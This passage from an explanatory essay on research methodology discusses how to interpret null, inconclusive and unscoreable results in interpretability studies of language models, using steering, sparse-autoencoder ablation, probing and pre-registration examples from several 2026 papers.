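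A defender of the assumption could reasonably object to the broad claim on the grounds that the team steered only a fifth of the mechanism and so had not really located it. That objection is a weaker defence of the common practice of picking a few prominent layers and expecting to control the behaviour there. The team says that the size of the lead can be measured only by intervening, but a researcher can read it from an unmodified run. Checking it first would have taken little effort and would have warned the team that an ordinary steering strength might fail.

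### A positive control that pushed the wrong way

Phi-4's null is credible because the recipe had visible effects elsewhere. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that was much better at detecting effects in some layers than in others. The researchers studied sparse autoencoder features in two small Pythia language models. They paired each feature with the next token that its activity best predicted, then tested whether the model uses the feature to predict that token in particular.

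To find out, they subtracted the feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. If ΔL is the increase in prediction error, the score for a feature is

S = (ΔL for its own token − ΔL elsewhere) / standard error

A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and the predictions of its own token got worse. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but belonged to other tokens. The other 55% either had no specific effect or had one the test could not detect.

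The researchers used a positive control to judge the test's sensitivity. For each token, they computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the token's score fastest. Removing this direction should harm predictions of that token more than predictions of other tokens.

| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Controls that acted in the wrong direction | Real features that passed |
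|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, removing the direction usually harmed other tokens more than the intended one. If a real feature at that layer were as hard to detect as the control, a null result would lower the probability that the feature has an effect from 50% to only 49%. The same calculation for layer 4 of the smaller model lowers it from 50% to 17%.

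But 42% of real features passed at the layer where only 7% of controls did, so the test was probably more sensitive than the control suggests. The control may be flawed, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of removing the whole component along that direction, as the intervention did. Either way, nobody had shown how often the test would detect a real effect at that layer, so a null result would have been weak evidence that there was no effect.

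The researchers relied on the control only for the two layers of the smaller model, where it never acted in the wrong direction. In those layers, the test detected the control in 90% of cases and passed 40% of real features. If real features were as easy to detect as the control and false positives were negligible, about 0.40/0.90, or 44%, would have a specific effect. The test's insensitivity would then explain few of the failures. However, real features may have weaker effects than control directions chosen for their influence. The 90% is also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the two layers using the same score that determines detection.

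Of the 222 features that failed the removal test, 100 passed a second test, in which the researchers activated features at points where they were normally inactive. This second test had no matched controls, so some of those passes may not be specific to the token. Still, failing the removal test is poor evidence that a feature has no causal role. The exact rates are exploratory, because the researchers changed how they paired features with tokens, how they removed a feature and several other choices after seeing the results of a first run.

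### A probe that could not read the answer

A precise result can be just as hard to interpret if the instrument does not work. In the registered test in *Before the Choice*, Gemma 4 31B read a description of a small graph and chose one of two paths. A probe then used the model's activations to pick, from six candidates, a state on the path the model had not chosen. The probe was correct on both versions of a graph in 2.0% of the 293 pairs. Independent guessing would be correct on both in 2.8%, and a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice was correct on both in 19.5%. The probe scored 17.4 percentage points below this baseline, with a 95% interval from 12.9 to 22.0.

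More data would hardly have changed that result. The test set was used up, so the authors went back to their development data to find out whether the activations lacked the information or the probe was unable to read it. The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. It represented each state's label by a fixed vector that did not depend on the surrounding text. Simpler probes read the model's choice from the same activations with 97 to 100% accuracy, so at least some information was readable. The study had a gate for whether the model could do the task, but no positive control to test whether the probe could recover a label it should have been able to find. Such a control could have revealed the problem before the test set was used.

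A better probe, which represented each label as the model had read it in context, identified the state in 69% of development pairs. This result was also ambiguous, because only two states were possible at that step, one on each path, and knowing the chosen one was enough to identify the other. A control that used this process of elimination succeeded in 82% of pairs.

For a follow-up, the authors built pairs of graphs in which the abandoned path splits in two and only one branch leads to a reward. The rewarded branch differs between the two graphs, while the choice, the candidates and the label representations stay the same. The authors first set chance at 25%, assuming that a probe without information would be right on both graphs that often. But if such a probe always gives opposite answers for the two graphs, it is right on both half the time, because the correct answers are also opposite.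 In simulations of this case, the original rule produced a false positive every time. The authors then scored each graph separately against 50% and tested family averages, which lowered the false-positive rate to about 2%.

In the first run, the positive control reached 39.9% accuracy, below the registered minimum of 80%, so the authors classed the null on the unchosen path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the control reached 88.6%. The probe decoded how the chosen path continued with 75.6% accuracy, but scored only 52.1% on the unchosen path (interval 48.0 to 55.7%). This result is exploratory, but it is more informative about the hypothesis than the registered null because the probe could decode comparable information. It makes an advantage of more than about 6 points over chance unlikely for this probe and this kind of prompt.

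Even that null depended on the order of the text. When the rules that differed came before the labels in the prompt, accuracy on the unchosen path was 70.3%. This does not contradict the null, because in that order the label representations could carry some of the information themselves, but it narrows the claim that the null supports.

The authors decided not to run a confirmatory test on about 600 new families. If the true advantage was the 2 points they had observed, the test would have had only about 35% power, and 80% power would have taken roughly 1,900 families. That is a good reason not to test for a 2-point advantage. But 35% power implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even if the true advantage was 2 points, the test would have had about a three in four chance of ruling out a 5-point advantage. Whether it was worth running depends on the smallest advantage that would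 have mattered.

### How broad a negative claim can be

A null on one vector bears very differently on different claims, even when the test is sensitive and precise:

| Claim | What the null shows |
|---|---|
| This vector changes the behaviour by at least 8 points on prompts of this kind | The claim is false, as far as the interval allows |
| Some direction at this layer changes the behaviour | One candidate has failed |
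| The model contains the relevant information | Very little, since the model may encode it in another form or not use it |
| Any direction that separates two behaviours can also control them | The claim is false, if this direction separates them |

The claim that some direction exists is the hardest to reject, because the researcher can test only some of the possibilities. Suppose she reliably tests a random 72 of the 2,304 combinations of prompts, layers, positions and strengths, and none works. Up to about 4% of all combinations, or more than 90, could still work. To support a broader negative claim, she could use an optimiser to find the best direction on her calibration data, then test it on held-out prompts. She would also need to show that the search works, for example by training a known direction into a copy of the model and checking that the optimiser finds it.

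Zhang and Yao (2026) make this distinction in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, a study of models that predict people's responses to sound. They report a minimum detectable effect with every null result. None of the methods they tried predicted physiological responses well, and they report only that they all failed, which leaves open whether the information is there.

Another of their results supports that caution. Their acoustic measurements predicted how tense or tender listeners found a piece of film music, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80, but the correlation for happiness was only 0.47. Musical happiness depends partly on harmony, which the measurements barely captured. Zhang and Yao recovered some of the missing information from the recordings by adding 39 measurements related to harmony and tone. This raised the correlation for happiness by 0.13, compared with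 an average of 0.045 for the other seven ratings.

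## Labels for results that are not positive

An abstract can say "we found no effect" after a precise null, an estimate too imprecise to settle the question, or a test that never ran. Some recent studies avoid this ambiguity by using several labels, each with its own conditions.

*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) uses four labels for results that are not positive. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) scores every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) sets one threshold for saying that a model uses an internal value and a lower one for saying that it does not. It labels results between the two thresholds "unclear" and tests that fail a validity check "unscorable".

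| Label | Used by | What happened | What may be concluded | What may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Li and Sreedhar | A valid test met its threshold | The prediction held in this setting | The theory behind it is right |
| Failed | Li and Sreedhar | A valid test missed its threshold | The prediction, as written, was wrong | There is no effect at all |
| Not supported | Yang | A test that could run missed at least one criterion | This version of the claim did not meet its bar | Every weaker version is false |
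| Unclear | Shalev Merin | The result fell between the thresholds for yes and no | The data do not settle the question | The effect is zero |
| Not tested | Yang | An earlier check failed, so the test did not run | The check failed | The hypothesis is false |
| Unscoreable or unscorable | Li and Sreedhar; Shalev Merin | A validity check failed | This test cannot give a verdict | The prediction failed |
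| Untestable | Yang | A precondition or a usable measurement was missing | This design cannot answer the question | No design could |
| Right-censored | Yang | An event had not occurred when the budget ran out | It did not occur within the budget | It would never occur |

"Failed" and "not supported" cover everything from a near miss to a reversed effect, so readers also need the estimate and its interval. The held-out set is still unopened when a hypothesis is labelled "not tested", but it has often been opened when the label is "unscoreable".

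### The action-map study

Yang studied how Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, keeps track of containers. Each container in a prompt is empty or holds red, blue, green or yellow, and an action empties it or fills it with one colour. The model might have a reusable internal operation for each action, such as "fill with red", that works on any container. To look for one, Yang fitted a map for each of the five actions:

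A(h) = Wh + b

Here h is the activation at the end of the prompt before the action, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for every container. If h′ is the activation that the model itself produces after the action, the error of the map is

error = ‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

The pass bar was an error below 0.50, on a scale where a perfect map has an error of 0 and leaving the activation unchanged gives an error of 1. Yang fitted the maps on four containers, chose their settings on a fifth and tested them on two others. Five actions in each of three generated datasets made 15 test cases.

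As a positive control, Yang built artificial activations from the 120 possible orderings of five objects, with actions that each swap two of the objects. These actions combine exactly by construction, and the test recovered them with errors below one ten-millionth. Yang then distorted the activations in two ways, so that a single map no longer fitted them exactly. At the strongest distortion, at least 24 of 30 cases had to fail one of the checks, but only 23 did. The registered label for this outcome was "structured calibration limited". The test can therefore detect exact maps, but it is still unclear how reliably it rejects imperfect ones.

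The main tests used layer 28, the earliest sampled layer where a probe could read a container's state and an intervention on that state changed the model's output. On held-out data, the probe was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a control trained on random labels. Replacing the activation with one that carried a different state multiplied the odds of the answer matching that state by about ten, relative to a control replacement.

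The maps did less well. Their average error on the two held-out containers was 0.519, and only 4 of the 15 cases were below the 0.50 threshold, so the verdict was "not supported". The result was close to the threshold, since all 15 cases would have passed at 0.58. When Yang later refitted the maps with the fifth container included, the average error fell to 0.474 and 14 cases passed. The refit came after the result, so the original verdict stood, but the refit suggests that the maps failed partly because they had been fitted on too few containers.

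Yang tested whether the maps compose by applying one after another and comparing the result with the model's activation after both actions. The composed maps had an error of 0.811, compared with 0.443 for a single map fitted directly to the pair of actions. Their predictions differed from the single map's by 0.794, above the limit of 0.50. Refitting barely changed this, so "not supported" is a much safer verdict here than for single actions.

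Applying only the last map gave an error of 0.685, which is lower than the error from applying both maps. A weaker test that only compared the two orders of composition could have led to the same data being labelled a success, because the correct order gave a lower error than the reverse in every pair of actions. In this task the last action overwrites the earlier one, so a container filled with red and then blue is blue. A task in which both actions leave a trace would test more fairly whether the model combines actions.

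Yang next planned to test whether the maps could undo an action. This required prompts that reliably made the model behave as if zero, one or two actions had taken place. The registered minimum success rate was 80%, but the best prompts succeeded 49.3% of the time, and 28.5% in the weakest condition. Yang stopped there and labelled the hypothesis "not tested".

Another part of the study trained small transformers from scratch on the orderings of five objects. In all six runs that counted, the models learned the task and their activations shared a geometry. After 33.55 million training examples, no run had produced maps that worked on held-out starting states, so the study labelled the result "right-censored". On the error scale used in this part, the final errors were between about 1.0 and 1.1, roughly what always predicting the average activation would give. More training might still produce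 such maps, but there was no sign that they were close.

The last hypothesis was that models with less consistent maps would also behave less coherently. Across 99 checkpoints, the correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.25. The measure was faulty because a model that had learned nothing could score well on it, since activations that are nearly identical for every state are easy to predict. At the start of one run, a probe identified the state only 3.3% of the time, yet the map errors were 0.09 and 0.12. By the time the probe reached 89.5%, the errors had risen to 0.81 and 0.92.

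Yang labels this result "not supported / not interpretable". That contradicts the paper's definitions, under which "not supported" applies only to tests that could be carried out. "Untestable" would fit better, but Yang doesn't use it for any of the paper's principal verdicts.

Reporting the whole study as "no reusable action maps found" would mislead readers in a different way for each part:

| Part of the study | Label | What "not found" would wrongly suggest |
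|---|---|---|
| Maps for single actions | Not supported | The maps predict nothing, though they remove almost half of the error |
| Maps applied in sequence | Not supported | No internal operation could compose, though the study tested only one kind of map |
| Undoing an action | Not tested | Someone tested the maps and they failed |
| Maps in newly trained models | Right-censored | More training could not produce them |
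| Maps and coherent behaviour | Not supported / not interpretable | The two are unrelated |

A single positive label would be just as misleading. At layer 4, the maps for single actions passed in all 15 cases, with an average error of 0.299, but interventions there had no detectable effect on the output. An author who combined the maps from layer 4 with the causal effect from layer 28 could have claimed to have found an operation that the model uses, although no layer met both conditions.

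### Three ways for a result to be missing

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) separates three kinds of missing result. The study follows a 30-million-parameter model that applies the same layers repeatedly. The model learns to answer questions by following a chain of relations from one entity to another. Lam-Muir asked whether a probe could read the answer from the model's activations before the model could give it, and whether the probe improved during training.

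Lam-Muir labelled the question about training "not cleanly evaluable". The probe used only questions that the model could not yet answer, so a question left the sample once the model learned it. A change in the probe's score could therefore come from the model or from the changing set of questions. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that stayed eligible over consecutive checkpoints and included at least two for each of the 40 possible answers. No such set existed for any of the 136 possible windows, even with windows of just two checkpoints, so Lam-Muir did not compute the curve of scores across checkpoints. It had ruled out in advance smoothing the curve or accepting fewer questions per answer, because the result would have measured something different.

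The paper attributes the shrinking sample to the model's progress, but that seems to be only part of the cause. From one checkpoint to the next, 54.6% of the eligible questions remained eligible, while 8.9% became ineligible because the model had started to answer them correctly. If both percentages have the same base, learning accounts for only about a fifth of the questions that dropped out. The planned curve fails either way, but a different eligibility rule might keep more of the questions.

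In the second case, an earlier version of the probe experiment produced a complete result, with a p-value, while an explicit halt was in force. The check meant to prevent this could not verify what it was supposed to. Lam-Muir permanently withdrew the result's confirmatory status and rebuilt the experiment on an independent set of questions. The new probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer (p = 0.013). This weak positive result does not restore the earlier result's confirmatory status.

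Withdrawing any result that was run during a halt prevents researchers from deciding, after seeing the result, whether the breach mattered. Otherwise, they could keep the results they liked and discard the rest. The rule may seem harsh, since running during a halt does not make the numbers wrong, but a withdrawn result can still suggest what to test next.

Another analysis was labelled "not evaluable" because its held-out set lacked the cases that the planned statistic needed. A positive control had shown that the procedure could produce a result when its conditions were met, so the problem was in the data.

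Each of these problems has a different remedy. The training curve needs a new design, the run during the halt needed a clean repetition, and the last analysis needs a better held-out set. Labelling all three "no result" would hide these differences from anyone who wanted to continue the work.

The study also has a right-censored result. The model trained on English-like sentences had not mastered five-step questions after at least 6,400 passes through the data. Its best accuracy was 91.3%, and mastery required more than 95%. Yang's small transformers have the same label, although they were far from their threshold. Reports of right-censored results should therefore include the last measured value.

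### Effects too small to count and too large to dismiss

Shalev Merin tested whether Qwen2.5-7B works out an intermediate value before it answers. In a typical problem, b is the sum or difference of two digits, the answer is a third number plus or minus b, and the model has to give the answer without writing out b. If the model computes b early and carries it forward, b should be present at the five token positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the activations at all five positions, in every layer, with those from a second problem.

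The registered label was "held" if the answer changed as predicted in at least 10% of pairs and the interval was above zero. It was "not held" if the upper end of the interval was below 2%. As a positive control, replacing the activations at one of the original digits had to change the answer in at least 30% of pairs.

| Pairs of problems | Answer changed as predicted | Upper end of interval | Positive control | Label |
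|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different b | 0.2–0.3% | 0.6–0.7% | 88–90% | Not held |
| Different answers | 8.1–8.3% | 10.3–10.7% | Over 99% | Unclear |

"Unclear" is a more accurate label for the second result than "positive" or "failure", because the model may weakly carry the answer, or something that depends on b, across those positions. The result would count as positive under an ordinary significance test, because its interval excludes zero, and as a failure under a simple pass-or-fail rule, because it is below 10%.

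A failed positive control can sometimes show that the model does not use the position being tested. In one task, replacing the whole activation at the last token of the prompt never changed the answer, so Shalev Merin labelled a test of one part of that activation "unscorable". But if replacing everything at a position has no effect, the answer does not depend on that position, at least in the layers tested. Merin labelled the same pattern "not used" in another task, where the model names the capital of the country that contains a given city. The two labels are hard to reconcile under the paper's own rule. Unlike a control at a different position, which would test only the method, a control at the same position also tests whether the model uses anything there.

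Shalev Merin also found a case where "not used" was wrong. In five small transformers known to use a certain value, one version of the intervention first removed every direction shared with the inputs, which left only 26 to 44% of the value's own directions. This version detected the value's use in three models but gave the label "not used" in a fourth, where the version without the removal step changed the answer in 97% of pairs. The interval in the fourth model was narrow, from −0.06 to −0.02, so a precise estimate did not prevent the wrong label when the intervention left out most of the directions it was meant to test.

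### Choosing a label

Four questions, asked in order, are enough to label most results:

1. Did the researcher measure the registered outcome? If a check failed first, the label is "not tested". If an expected event had not happened when the budget ran out, it is "right-censored". If the design cannot produce the quantity at all, it is "untestable".
2. Did the intervention happen? If not, the result is "unscoreable".
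3. Could the test detect an effect of this kind? If its positive control failed, the result is also "unscoreable", and the report should give this as the reason.
4. Does the interval exclude effects that matter? If it lies wholly below the smallest effect of interest, the result is a "null". If it includes that value, the result is "inconclusive". If it lies wholly above, the result is positive. An interval wholly on the wrong side of zero is "reversed".

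The third question is whether the method works. The number of prompts matters for the fourth question because it determines the width of the interval.

Suppose three researchers each steer a model to make it agree less often with false statements. All three have pre-registered an 8-percentage-point drop in agreement as the smallest effect of interest.

| Researcher | Fall in agreement (95% interval) | Did the intervention happen? | Did the positive control work? | Label |
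|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 point (−3 to 5) | Yes | Yes | Null |
| Ben | 1 point (−9 to 11) | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Cleo | 0 points (−1 to 1) | No | Not run | Unscoreable |

Ada and Ben have the same estimate, but only Ada's data rule out a fall of 8 points. Cleo has the narrowest interval because her code added the vector to a copy of the activations that the model never used. If she had started with the fourth question, she would have reported what looked like the most convincing null. Xun's trigger that never fired nearly led to the same mistake.

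Ada's label also depends on her choice of 8 points, so it should always appear with the smallest effect of interest.

Whether an analysis was registered is separate from how it came out. Shalev Merin lists registration and outcome in separate columns for every analysis in the paper, including pilots and analyses added after the results. In such a list, Lam-Muir's withdrawn result would keep its outcome and lose only its confirmatory status.

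### Can a label shelter a favoured idea?

A researcher who dislikes a result can usually find something wrong with the instrument. If she may then label the prediction "untestable", she never has to count a result against her idea. Suppose 8 of her 20 predictions pass and 12 fail. If she labels six of the failures untestable, her success rate rises from 40% (8 of 20) to 57% (8 of 14), although each decision may look reasonable on its own.

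The remedy is to register the conditions for each label, count every branch of the study, and state in advance which results would refute the main claims. Li and Sreedhar did all three. They trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and observed that it learned a rule and then lost it. For prompts such as "Sue cried because", the model preferred "she" to "he" 94% of the time by step 925, but almost never by step 3,500. They then edited the training data to find out what determines whether the model keeps the rule.

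The study's registration allowed a result to be voided if an instrument had failed its preconditions, for instance because the model's measured preference for the rule never reached a set minimum, or if an edit to the training data had damaged unrelated abilities. Of the 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. The success rate was 65% among the predictions that could be scored. Across all 42, it would have been 52% if the eight unscoreable predictions had all failed and 71% if they had all passed. Publishing these counts lets readers calculate how much a study's voided results could change its success rate.

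One of the voided results had matched the prediction that changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at a certain rate would destroy the rule. The change destroyed the rule in all three runs, but Li and Sreedhar voided the result because in two of those runs the model also lost its ability to choose between "a" and "an". Because the gate removes successes as well as failures, it is less likely to be a way to hide failed predictions.

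All eight unscoreable predictions are among the 23 about the mechanism and the interventions on the pronoun rule. Of the other 15, 10 passed and 5 failed. The causal part of the paper therefore has less support than the overall count suggests.

Li and Sreedhar also registered seven falsifiers, results that would count as refuting a group of predictions. Two occurred. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that every model trained on web text would end up following the rule less than half of the time, but one still followed it 77% of the time. They had also predicted that adding enough supporting sentences to the web text would restore the rule, but it did not, even at three times the density that sustains the rule in a corpus of simple stories.

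That failed prediction became the paper's main finding, that such rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore. Without the registration, readers would not know that the authors had expected the opposite. The finding is still tentative because it concerns one rule in one small model, and seeing no recovery in six runs at the two highest doses is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to 39%.

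The five other falsifiers did not occur, but one could not be scored because it needed valid measurements from at least two of three runs and only one run supplied them. Li and Sreedhar disclose this, and they had named the outcome beforehand as "behavioral non-rescue, mechanism unscoreable". A fairer count would be two of six, with one unscoreable. Falsifiers need the same labels as predictions, because otherwise a failed measurement can make a theory appear to have survived a test.

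Counting every branch also means showing where each candidate dropped out. Cao and Wang label a whole family of explanations "unsupported" only after every candidate on a list fixed in advance has failed. In their study of sentence parsing, none of the 36 candidates for one family passed, but only 12 failed the test of causal use on their own results. The other 24 could not pass that test because they belonged to groups that had already failed at an earlier stage, so their result for causal use is closer to "not tested".

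These rules do not stop a researcher from registering gates that she expects to fail so that her idea is never tested. Running a known effect through the gates first would expose this, and a registration could also limit how many results may be unscoreable before the main claim must be withdrawn. An idea protected this way still gains no support, because she cannot cite a failed gate as a test that the idea passed.

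### A survey of 141 hypotheses

Publishing every result changes how readers see the successful ones. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Most concern whether the arrangement of genes in the models' activations reflects biology, for example whether genes that regulate each other lie close together. An automated system based on a language model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the code and ran the tests.

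About 70 of the hypotheses were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 were at least positive in direction. The number of positive results then shrank as the controls became stricter:

| Requirement | Hypotheses that met it | Share of 141 |
|---|---|---|
| An effect in the predicted direction | About 40 | 28% |
| Survived the main control | About 27 | 19% |
| Survived the strictest audit | Fewer than 15 | About 10% |

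A paper that reported only the 40 positive results would have given a very different impression, because it would have left out at least 15 hypotheses whose large effects disappeared under strict controls. One of the largest effects was in the predicted direction in all six comparisons but survived the controls in only one. It would have looked like a strong finding if it had been published alone with a weak control.

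Some labels in the full list are still in doubt because the biological databases used as the correct answers are incomplete. Kendiukhov acknowledges that some negative results may reflect missing entries. Those results would be inconclusive or unscoreable under the four questions above, so there may be fewer than 70 true nulls.

The surviving hypotheses also need further testing. The search was exploratory, because the system chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results from the same tissues. If all 141 hypotheses had been false, single tests at the 5% level would still have produced about seven positive results, though many of the surviving hypotheses had to pass more than one test. The strictest audit compared the signal with the strongest control. The signal was higher by 0.012 in immune tissue but lower by 0.008 in lung tissue. It was lower by 0.023 in a second lung dataset, the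 only one of the three that Kendiukhov had kept out of all parameter tuning.
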